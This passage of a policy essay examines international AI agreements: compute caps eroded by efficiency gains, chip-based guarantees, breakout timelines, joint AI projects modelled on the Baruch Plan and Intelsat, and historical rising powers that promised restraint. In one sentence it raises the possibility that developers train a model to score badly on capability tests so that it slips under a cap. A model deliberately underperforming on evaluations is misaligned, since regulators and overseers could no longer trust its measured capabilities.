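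Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how chips with such guarantees could preserve a balance of power. States could cap the compute or data used to train a model, cap its scores on capability tests, require its owner to give rivals access to it, or give each bloc a veto over training runs that go beyond the existing frontier. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. It is meant to give the weaker side something to bargain with, as the threat of sabotage is supposed to, but with less risk of war.

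Limits built into AI chips could help with a problem that inspections don't solve. A government that expels inspectors can use its chips however it likes the same day. If the chips themselves enforce the limits, the government first has to break into them or make new ones, which gives other states time to react.

### How quickly a compute cap leaks

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take D operations to train today and the cap is C. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the cap stops preventing that model after t years, where

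gᵗ = D/C

The table shows how long a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would last.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | If the dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP today | If it takes 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 1.2 times | 12.6 years | 25.3 years |

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study, done before AI systems did much AI research, so the current rate may be higher. Progress can also come in jumps. The same study found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would use up most of a tenfold safety margin, and ordinary progress at the threefold rate would use up the rest in less than four months.

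Governments could respond by repeatedly lowering the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that proposals generally expect this, and that Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold. In the MIRI draft, officials could change it with immediate effect for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. But the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall too. After three years of threefold annual gains, 16 chips could do the work of 432. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would then have to find clusters with less computing power than a single H100, and before long, home computers.

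This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers and that a few hundred matter most, so governments could track many of them. They compare this with the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research. If the restrictions cut yearly progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, a cap with a tenfold margin would last more than 12 years instead of two.

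A ban would be hardest to enforce against a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers, as the draft admits. Enforcement may also have become harder since 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought existing AI systems were probably not capable enough to do much of the forbidden research themselves. Rendall and colleagues noted that AI agents now do much of the engineering. A government could use permitted models on permitted chips to look for forbidden methods, and inspectors would find this much harder to recognise than a large training run.

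Aarne and Petrie expect better algorithms to help those with the most compute too, so the largest projects should stay ahead of small ones. Like Baker and colleagues, they think an agreement can focus on the most advanced systems while defences against the rest improve. This is a reasonable answer to fears about terrorists with a few chips, but it doesn't preserve the balance between two great powers. If both train at the same compute cap, but one triples the efficiency of its methods each year while the other doubles it, after five years the first has the equivalent of 7.6 times the other's compute. A country with more chips could also run more AI researchers and so improve its methods faster. A cap on test scores would address this more directly, but developers might train a model to do badly on the tests.

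### The head start left to a violator

Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the treaty. The *Yamato*, the first of the giant battleships it built afterward, entered service about four years after construction began. Japan's rivals therefore had years to respond.

A state leaving an AI treaty might move much faster, because it would still have its data centres. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about 12 days, and 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. A country with five times as many chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than a month. A common cap on training that lets states keep their chips can therefore leave them with very unequal chances of breaking out.

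After the training run, the violator would still need to turn the model into military power. Its rival would also have chips and could restart its own programme. The violator's head start is the time the rival loses before restarting, plus whatever the violator learned in secret.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose too much of the benefit of existing AI, and because inspections and the threat of force should be enough. Their draft does let the council limit how many new chips the world makes each year. Limiting each country's total stock of chips would be closer to the Washington treaty's approach. Aarne and Petrie note that governments could enforce such a limit without special hardware by tracking chips from the factory.

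Limits built into chips can shorten or lengthen a violator's head start. They slow a government that openly abandons the treaty. But if it secretly discovers a flaw that unlocks all its chips at once, its rivals are still restricted by their own hardware. With chips that only report what they are doing, rivals can respond as soon as the reports stop. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than ones with built-in rules, unless a violator could do decisive damage within hours. They add that if an agreement based only on verification collapsed, an especially fast race could follow, because everyone would have unrestricted chips ready to use.

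They also estimate how large a head start an agreement can tolerate. The payoffs are those of the earlier race example, in which mutual restraint is worth 1, with W for the value of winning and D for the chance of disaster. If P is the first defector's chance of winning when there is no disaster, neither state gains by defecting when

W(1 − D)P < 1

With W = 1.5 and D = 10%, the agreement holds if defecting first gives less than a 74% chance of winning, which is equivalent to the earlier 52% detection threshold. The model somewhat overstates the agreement's stability, because most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone die, which makes racing less frightening than the model assumes.

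### Would the leader agree?

The United States would give up more than China under a common cap, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice the American lead. They argue that the lead is worth little if it ends in extinction. They think even a 10% risk should persuade governments to stop, though they concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025. They suggest starting with hotlines and exchanging information, and introducing binding limits only later. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so the American lead may not be large.

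The leading state may prefer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, under which it would continue to develop AI but promise, with some means of checking, not to build weapons that would defeat others' nuclear forces. The lagging state has good reason to refuse, because by the time someone invents an unforeseen weapon, it may be too far behind to object. It does better to demand a balance while it still has military and economic strength to bargain with.

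In the same model, a larger share could persuade the leader to join an agreement. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, with W = 1.5 and D = 10% as before. Racing is then worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than an equal agreement, but only 0.27 to the other state. The other state could therefore offer the leader a larger share and still do better than by racing, as Japan did when it accepted 60%. Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions of this kind. In principle, some division will satisfy both states whenever W(1 − D) is below 2, because together they then lose by racing. The leader still has to trust that the concessions will continue, so they work best if they last only as long as the limits do.

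This bargain becomes impossible if both states think they are ahead. If each puts its own chance of winning at 80%, each wants at least 1.08 from an agreement worth 2 in total. American officials tend to assume that the United States leads, while many Chinese experts expect their country's approach to pay off in the long run. If each state instead put its chance at 50%, racing would be worth about 0.68 to each, and both would gain from an equal cap.

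## The Baruch Plan and joint AI projects: sharing control and benefits

A cap on AI leaves each state with its own data centres, and so able to break out of the agreement. States could instead put the dangerous technology under joint ownership, so that no state has its own programme to race with. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

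### A monopoly that could not last

Early that year Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee to plan the American position. It relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. Robert Oppenheimer was their physicist. They finished their plan in March, and Atomic Archive reproduces it in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

The Baruch Plan proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every plant that could make bomb material and would control the supply of uranium. Nations could still run safer facilities, such as research reactors, under licence. This would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

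The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its plants against the countries that hosted them. They wanted to spread the plants among the major powers, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs. A seizure would be an obvious warning, and the others would have time to respond because the country responsible would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

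The United States was the declining state, since its monopoly was likely to disappear within five to twenty years whatever it did. The plan would end the monopoly sooner, but in exchange no country would own atomic weapons. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants divided the American advantage into facilities and knowledge. Balancing the facilities between countries would take years, and until then the United States would be ahead if the plan collapsed. The United States could never take back knowledge it had shared, so the consultants suggested releasing it in stages. They guessed that theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no time at all, because building the bomb would still take many years.

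### Who disarms first?

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties for violations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Acheson's group had deliberately left these out to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment, and said that no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

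The Authority would first take control of raw materials. The United States would hand over its plants and secrets in stages, and would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. In an October speech reported in Papers Past's *United States' Stand*, Baruch said his country would not surrender the bomb unless it knew that others could not make one.

Five days after Baruch's June speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had before discussing how to enforce the ban. He refused any limit on the veto. In July he told the commission that no inspection could guarantee peace, and that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators (press report in Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*). The Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

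The danger in each proposal is easiest to see if the process stops halfway.

| Order of steps | Soviet programme at the halfway point | American bombs at the halfway point | Side at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls first (Baruch) | Under international control | Still in American hands | Soviet Union |
| Ban first (Gromyko) | Perhaps continuing in secret | Destroyed | United States |

The United States feared that the Soviet Union would sign a ban on atomic weapons, break it and veto any punishment. It had brought most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to balance the Soviet army in Europe. Baruch's delegation wanted a ban, but only as part of a wider treaty. In its proposals for the commission's final report, the delegation said that a ban alone could not protect the countries that obeyed it (Wilson Center, 1946).

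Soviet leaders had equally good reasons for doubt. They would have had to open their territory and give up their own programme in return for American disarmament later, once the controls were "adequate". The United States and its friends had a majority at the United Nations, so they would have had great influence over that judgement. If the Americans had then changed their minds, they would still have had the bombs, while the Soviet Union would have lost years of work.

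Splitting the deal into small matching steps would have helped little, because a state's first few bombs matter far more than later ones.

The commission approved the plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

### Was a deal possible?

Historians disagree about whether better American terms could have changed the result. Some blame Baruch's insistence on penalties and his refusal to adjust the order of steps. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. Others think Stalin would have refused any plan that denied him the bomb.

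Stalin's papers mostly support the second view. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, and Molotov suggested the idea after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for ignoring control. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

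This evidence shows that a deal with Stalin was very unlikely. But even a less suspicious Soviet leader would have had reason to reject Baruch's terms, since the Americans would disarm last and he too would have had to trust them to do it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021), which studies the period for lessons about other powerful technologies, found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. In 1946, ten of twelve governments supported the plan, but this was not enough because one of the other two was the Soviet Union, the rival the plan had to bind.

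### One AI system for both sides

A joint AI project could ease the commitment problem by removing the lead that one state would otherwise have to promise not to exploit. If the United States and China received every new system from the same project on the same day, neither would need to trust the other to show restraint. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests, more speculatively, that an international body offering legitimate access to powerful AI could make competition between states less unstable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the most advanced work might be easier to secure in one institution than across many projects.

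Access to the same system would not make the two countries equally powerful, though. A country with 10 units of computing power could run two and a half times as many copies of the system as a country with 4. A country with more factories could also build more of the weapons the system designed. Rivals in a joint project would therefore have to share some of their computing power as well, or accept a smaller shift in power.

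Three proposals for such a project differ widely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a project named after Europe's physics laboratory, which would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The project's main aims are to make AI trustworthy and to strengthen Europe's economy and security. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a tentative plan based on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

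| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada, with partial membership for others | Open to all states, perhaps with the United States and China as champions | The United States and eight allies as founders; others, including China, can buy shares |
| Votes | National representatives, with supermajorities for strategic decisions | No voting rules | 52% for the United States; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
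| Computing power | One to five sites in member countries | One secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore, or a few linked laboratories | Half in the United States, half in the other founding countries |
| Model weights | The institution keeps the riskiest and publishes or licenses others | On isolated computers at the site | Encrypted, with a part held by each founder |
| Leaving | The original CERN asks for about seven years' commitment; expulsion for serious breaches | No exit rules | No exit clause in the draft treaty |

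The figure for the European sites comes from an earlier report, the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*. The European project would leave American and Chinese companies free to continue, so it could help Europe keep up but would not stop a race between the United States and China.

MAGIC comes closest to the 1946 plan, because its members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether such a ban is politically feasible. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But no country's security depended on those chemicals, and companies could sell a substitute.

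### What Intelsat does and does not show

Intelsat is the strongest evidence that a leading country may choose to share a valuable technology. The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s, but it chose an international one, mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the 1964 interim agreement, which gave the United States about 60% of the votes but required another 12.5% from other members for important decisions. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them for good.

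The United States also promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. It kept this promise, and from 1973 no country could have more than 40% of the votes. This seems only partly encouraging, because everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States was promising to give up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead in AI is growing.

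The draft AI treaty has the same two stages. Its permanent terms would come no later than five years after the project builds AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner. The allies would therefore probably negotiate when the United States needed them least, because its dependence on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories will matter less once it has enough chips. Allies who want a larger say would do better to demand it at the start.

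The plan offers even less to China. Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founding member, though the proposal leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join later. Non-founders could buy up to 23% of the shares. Even if China bought all of them, it could not block a major decision, because the founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough for the required two-thirds.

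If China stayed outside the consortium, it would face the combined AI effort of the United States and its allies. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that outsiders would find it harder to gain access to the leading system by threatening war or withholding parts for chips, because the consortium would be stronger and could include the whole chip supply chain. The consortium may help the allies restrain Washington, but it makes China's commitment problem worse.

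### Four ways joint control could fail

A member might steal the shared model. If both sides already use it, the thief gains little at first, but could then train its copy further in secret or remove its safeguards. Under Forethought's plan, decrypting the model would require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so the United States would need five others to agree. Two rivals could each hold one of two keys, so neither could decrypt the model alone. But the model has to be decrypted inside the chips to run, and engineers with physical access to those chips might be able to copy it.

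This is also why leaving matters so much. A state that left with only its part of an encrypted model couldn't use it, but its scientists would still know how the joint project trained the model. A waiting period before they could join a national programme might help if it could be enforced.

A host state might seize the data centres on its soil. The 1946 proposal addressed this risk by giving each major power a similar share of the facilities. That approach would suit the United States and China better than Forethought's coalition, in which the United States would hold half the computing power and the other eight founders about 6% each on average. If the United States seized its half, the other eight would have to combine their shares to match it. A neutral site avoids this problem, but its host would need protection from both the United States and China.

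Forethought would add switches that let the founders' leaders shut the data centres down. Between rivals, these could be dangerous if each side could turn off the other's half and keep its own running, because each would want to act first, like Fearon's gunslingers. It would be safer if any shutdown stopped every site at once, though either side could then halt the whole project to extract concessions. The switches would also have to keep working if the host's engineers tried to remove them. In 1946 a country that seized a plant would still have needed a year to build an arsenal, whereas a country that seized a working AI system could use it immediately.

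Members might run secret national projects alongside the joint one. Inspectors would have to look for them, as with any limit on national projects, but if the joint project had a monopoly, any large training run elsewhere would clearly break the rules. Forethought also suggests keeping the joint project well ahead by making its training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, a tenfold difference gives a lead of about two years. Such a lead could deter cheating, but the larger training runs would also make the systems that people fear arrive sooner. The approach works only if the joint project's discoveries do not leak to the secret projects.

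Finally, the members might deadlock. Forethought's proposal avoids this by using a simple majority and giving the United States 52% of the votes, but no rival would entrust its security to a majority it did not control. The United States and China would probably each insist on a veto over new training runs and the release of new models. They would then need to agree beforehand on what happens if they disagree. For example, existing models could keep running while new training stops. A state with a secret project could exploit this rule by blocking every decision while its own work continued.

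Baruch's objection to the veto therefore still applies to violations, because a state should not be able to block the penalty for its own cheating. The other side must also be able to impose the penalty. Automatic loss of access to the joint system would be more believable than military punishment of a nuclear power, but it would do little to a state that had already copied the system.

Allies could accept most of these arrangements because they already share secrets and don't fear attack from one another. Rivals would need equal shares of the computing power, two keys and a shutdown that affects both sides. They would also have to let each other's experts into their most valuable laboratories, and neither government seems close to accepting this. Rivals might find it easier to begin with a narrow task, such as research on AI safety or medicine, before either side depended on the project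 for its security.

### Promises to share the benefits

A state that refuses to share control of AI might still offer to share the benefits. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis, one of MAGIC's designers, and colleagues distinguish between sharing resources such as computing power, giving access to AI systems and paying out part of the proceeds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* treats benefit sharing as a way to persuade states that are behind in AI to sign a treaty, and cites Dennis and colleagues' suggestion that it may also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market.

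The commitment problem depends on who controls the benefit after power has shifted. In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning falls at once from 0.7 to 0.3, and war today is worth 6 to it. It will keep the peace only if it gets everything today and about 0.56 in every later period, but a rising state that makes those later payments itself can cut them to 0.2.

Now suppose the declining state already holds an asset that produces its share, and the rising state can take the asset only by war. War would give the rising state 0.7 minus the 0.1 it would lose by fighting, or 0.6. It will leave the declining state alone as long as peace gives it at least 0.6, so the declining state can keep up to 0.4. If the asset also makes its owner stronger, the owner can keep more.

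| Arrangement | Chance of winning after the shift | Share in each later period | Value of peace today | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rising state can stop paying | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | Conflict |
| The declining state holds the asset | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.6 | Conflict |
| The asset also strengthens its owner | 0.46 | 0.56 | 6.04 | Peace |

With possession alone, peace can survive a sudden shift of up to about 0.24, compared with about 0.04 without it. The difference is large because the rising state now has to start a war to break its word, when before it only had to stop paying. Peace can survive a fall of 0.4 only if the asset also makes its owner harder to defeat.

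Most proposals for sharing AI profits resemble the first row. Forethought would set aside 10% of the project's shares for countries that follow its rules, with half divided equally and half by population. China would receive about 1% of all shares. The United States could not cut China off alone, because two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders would be needed to decide that a country had broken the rules. But China would still depend on a group made up of the United States and its allies.

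Foreigners could instead buy shares directly in AI companies. The shares would be legal property, and a government that seized them would alarm other investors. But it could also take most of their value through taxation, and *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* accepts that tax rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation. Shareholders in an American company rely on American courts to enforce their claims, so their shares remain within reach of the state that might break the promise.

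### The bargain over peaceful nuclear energy

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known attempt to trade restraint for benefits. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and states with the technology agreed to help them use it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

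The promise to disarm had no deadline and no penalty. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons, and many other members regard this as a broken bargain. Most have stayed in the treaty anyway. But they also benefit when their neighbours have no nuclear weapons, and many have the protection of a nuclear ally, so the treaty's survival does not prove that the promised benefits keep members in it.

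Help with nuclear energy was easier to deliver, but the recipient often still depended on the supplier. India's experience shows the problem, although it never joined the treaty. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for two reactors at Tarapur. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the rules and American deliveries eventually stopped. India still had the reactors, which left it in a much better position than if it had only been promised electricity from an American reactor. But it needed another fuel supplier, and France later agreed to become one.

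Giving the recipient more independence creates a different danger, because a state that can enrich its own uranium does not need to worry about its fuel supply but also has much of what it needs to make a bomb. The consultants of 1946 proposed that the international Authority own the dangerous plants and place them to keep a balance between the powers, while each host country received the electricity they produced. A host would then have something valuable on its own soil without the right to use the plant for weapons.

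AI chips raise the same difficulty. If the United States gave China chips to run a shared system, China could keep using them after a quarrel, but it might also use them to train its own system. Chips that could run only approved models would reduce this risk, provided the United States could not switch them off at will. China would also need replacements, because AI chips last about four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations. If deliveries stopped, China would have a few years to find another source, whereas a state that received only money or online access could be cut off the same day.

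## Germany, the United States and China: rising powers that promised restraint

If a declining state holds nothing its rival would have to fight for, it must rely on that rival's restraint. Germany promised restraint after 1871 and again in 1990, and China has done so since 2003. The United States overtook Britain peacefully around 1900 after promising very little.

### Why would anyone believe such a promise?

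An aggressive state can claim peaceful aims as easily as a restrained one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, therefore studies costly signals, gestures that hurt or endanger the state making them. He finds that these signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose a rival's trust is worth 10 units to a restrained state, which wants lasting cooperation, and 15 to an aggressive one, which wants to catch the rival unprepared. If either state would lose 12 units by making a gesture, only the aggressive one would make it, so the gesture would not reassure the rival. But the restrained state might lose only 4 units by scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for attack, while the aggressive one might lose 18. Only the restrained state would scrap them, so doing so would give the rival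 evidence of restraint.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, cut his forces in Europe and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. A leader who planned to expand would hardly have given up so much. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* also found strong support for the direction of the effects Kydd predicts. But a signal shows only what a state wants at the time. This eases an information problem, but a gesture eases a commitment problem only if it would also leave a later leader worse off for breaking the promise.

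In *When Right Makes Might*, Goddard (2018) doubts that costly signals have such clear meanings. She argues that governments judge a rising power largely by how it justifies its demands. Its aims look limited if it appeals to accepted rules and revolutionary if it flouts them. The United States largely ignored real Soviet troop cuts under Nikita Khrushchev, while Neville Chamberlain took Hitler's appeals to national self-determination seriously even as Germany rearmed. Her theory is about what governments come to believe, and those beliefs may be wrong, as Chamberlain's were.

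David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) focuses more on the declining state. According to Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein asks when states cooperate with a rising power for short-term gain and when they try to constrain it. He argues that leaders who think mainly about the near future cooperate, because the gains are immediate and the danger is distant and uncertain.

Suppose trade with a rising power is worth 1 unit a year to a declining state, but will let the rising power inflict a loss of 40 units in twenty years. If the declining state's government values each year's gains and losses at 0.9 times those of the year before, the trade is worth 8.8 units today and the loss is 4.9, so it trades. If it uses 0.99 instead, the trade is worth 18.2 and the loss is 32.7, so it tries to hold the rising power back. But if it also thinks the loss is only 50% likely, the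 expected loss falls to 16.4, and it trades. A rising state therefore has a reason to seem harmless while its rivals put off deciding whether to hold it back.

### Germany after 1871

Prussia united Germany by winning three wars in seven years. When it attacked Denmark in 1864 over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, its minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, said he was upholding a treaty of 1852. Goddard argues in *When Right Makes Might*, and in an earlier article (Goddard 2008), that such appeals to shared rules prevented a coalition against Prussia. They made Prussia look restrained, left other states with few grounds to object and presented its expansion as protecting its identity. Austria even joined the attack. Two years later Prussia defeated Austria and annexed both duchies.

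After 1871 Bismarck said that Germany had all the territory it wanted. The claim was believable mainly because restraint served his interests. Germany had taken Alsace and Lorraine from France, and Bismarck feared that France would find allies to help win them back. In 1875, after German newspapers hinted at a preventive war, Britain and Russia warned him not to attack France. In 1887 Germany and Russia signed the secret Reinsurance Treaty, in which each promised to stay neutral in most wars the other might fight.

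Bismarck's restraint lasted nineteen years, until Emperor William II forced him out of office in March 1890. The new government let the Reinsurance Treaty lapse, although Russia wanted to renew it. Russia had allied with France by 1894. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet that alarmed Britain.

The change of leaders explains only part of what happened. Bismarck had already damaged relations with Russia in 1887 by stopping the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, which drove Russia to borrow in Paris. Germany was also growing richer, and a stronger Germany might have wanted more under any leader. But it dropped the treaty within months of Bismarck's fall, when the country was hardly stronger than before, so the new leaders were probably the cause. The fleet came later and needed an industrial economy that Germany had not had in 1871. Because the chancellor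 answered to the emperor and the treaty was secret, nobody outside the government could stop it from lapsing. Parliament did have to approve the fleet, and it did so in 1898 and again in 1900.

### The United States and Britain

Britain and the United States went to war in 1812, but in 1817 they agreed to keep only a few small warships on the Great Lakes, and that agreement is still in force. Goddard thinks Britain accepted American growth in this period because the United States seemed likely to follow the rules Britain favoured.

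By the 1890s the American economy was much larger than Britain's, and the United States began to make demands. In 1895 it insisted that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration. Richard Olney, the secretary of state, told Britain that the United States was practically sovereign in the Americas. Britain agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal awarded it most of the disputed land. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to prevent exclusive American control of a canal across Central America. In 1903 a British judge sided with the Americans over the border between Alaska and Canada, and by 1906 Britain had withdrawn its last garrisons from Canada.

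The United States offered little in return. Its clearest promise was to open the canal to ships of all nations on equal terms. In 1912 Congress broke that promise by exempting American coastal shipping from the tolls. Britain protested, and in 1914 a new president, Woodrow Wilson, persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption. A change of leadership can also restore a promise.

Edelstein's and Goddard's theories explain Britain's patience differently, and British government papers could help decide between them. If Edelstein is right, the papers should show that ministers put off the American question because of more immediate dangers, and took a harder line when those dangers eased. If Goddard's argument about 1817 also holds for the 1890s, the papers should show that ministers cared about how the Americans justified each demand and resisted the demands that broke accepted rules.

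The Venezuelan dispute mostly supports Edelstein. Britain gave way to a sweeping American claim while it was worried about South Africa and Germany, although the United States did at least invoke an accepted procedure by demanding arbitration. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, understood the long-term shift in power. He wrote in 1902 that Britain could have reduced American power by intervening in the American Civil War, and that such a chance would not come again. Costly signals explain little here. The American army had fewer than 30,000 men before 1898, which must have calmed British fears for Canada, but it was small because the country had no strong neighbours.

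Peace between Britain and the United States has lasted for more than a century, helped by shared enemies in two world wars and the Cold War. The United States has not tried to take Canada by force since the War of 1812, though it could probably have done so by 1918. It did use its power against Britain in 1956, when it refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Suez. Britain had lost much of its influence but had little reason to fear for its survival, so the terms it faced after the shift were much better than those that lead to war in Fearon's model.

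### Germany in 1990

When East and West Germany prepared to unite, the Soviet Union was the declining state. It still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and legal rights there dating from the Second World War. Britain and France had similar rights and were also uneasy about a larger Germany.

The two German states and the four wartime Allies signed the Two Plus Four Treaty in September 1990. The official British text, *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1991), commits Germany to making no territorial claims and having no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also repeats a German undertaking to cut the two states' combined armed forces from well over half a million troops to 370,000 within three to four years. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its own forces by the end of 1994, and the treaty explicitly links this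 withdrawal to the German cuts. Soviet troops could therefore stay while Germany reduced its forces, which avoided the kind of dispute over who should disarm first that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

The treaty leaves Germany free to belong to alliances, but does not mention the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) or the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Membership of both probably reassured Germany's western neighbours more than the limit on troops did. NATO placed most German forces under a joint command, and with American protection Germany did not need its own nuclear weapons. In the European Community, Germany agreed to replace the mark with a common currency, though historians disagree about whether France demanded this in return for accepting unification. Membership constrained Germany because leaving either organisation would have harmed it badly.

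The troop limit may not be legally binding. Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed the figure with Gorbachev in July 1990, and his government announced it the next month at talks on conventional forces. The treaty quotes that announcement, and the four Allies merely "take note" of it. *Zur Personalstärke der deutschen Streitkräfte im Lichte des Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrags* (2025), by the German Bundestag's research service, examines whether the limit is binding. The wording could describe a purely political promise, and most of the treaty restates duties that Germany already had. But the limit was important to the Soviet Union's acceptance of unification, which suggests that the two sides meant it to be binding.

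So far Germany has not needed to test this. It had 185,600 soldiers in June 2026, about half the limit of 370,000, according to the Polish analyst Gotkowska in *„Najsilniejsza armia w Europie”?*. It plans to have 260,000 active soldiers and 200,000 reservists by 2035. The active force would still be well below the limit, but the total would exceed it by 90,000, so whether Germany is keeping its promise may come to depend on whether reservists count. A 2026 bill in the Bundestag describes the reserve as an integral part of the armed forces even in peacetime.

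Few of Germany's neighbours would want to enforce the limit now. Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in 2023, and Germany suspended it in April 2024. NATO's defence plans depend on a stronger German army. Gotkowska still reports concern about Germany's growing power and suggests that Poland work closely with other allies to balance it.

The ban on nuclear weapons has also lasted, although American protection now looks less certain. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has ruled out a German bomb and cited the treaty as one reason, the news site stol.it reports. In January 2026 he said that European countries had begun discussing a shared nuclear umbrella, according to Reuters' *Merz says Germany exploring shared nuclear umbrella with European allies* (2026). That July he announced that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise before the end of the year (South China Morning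 Post). The treaty has no exit clause, and *Loslösung vom Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (2026), another paper by the Bundestag's research service, concludes that no party can end it alone. It adds that the nuclear ban only confirms older obligations, so even the end of the treaty would not free Germany to build a bomb.

In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave Gorbachev an unwritten assurance that NATO would not move "one inch" to the east. Russian leaders have since called NATO's expansion a betrayal. American officials reply that Baker was talking about East Germany and that nobody signed such a promise. The 1990 treaty on German reunification bars foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany but doesn't limit NATO further east. By the time NATO expanded, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was too weak to prevent it.

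### China's "peaceful rise"

In November 2003 Zheng Bijian, an adviser to the Chinese leadership, described China's path as a "peaceful rise". He said China would grow through trade and would not seek dominance as Germany and Japan had. China's leaders soon adopted the phrase, but in 2004 they replaced it with "peaceful development". Some Chinese critics had thought "rise" sounded threatening, and others had thought "peaceful" might weaken the warning to Taiwan not to declare independence.

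China gave up nothing by promising restraint, but its dependence on foreign markets after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 made the promise plausible. Goddard describes how some scholars thought China's stake in the existing economic order gave it a reason to avoid revolutionary policies. China was also much weaker than the United States, so other countries could not tell whether it intended to remain restrained or was waiting until it was stronger.

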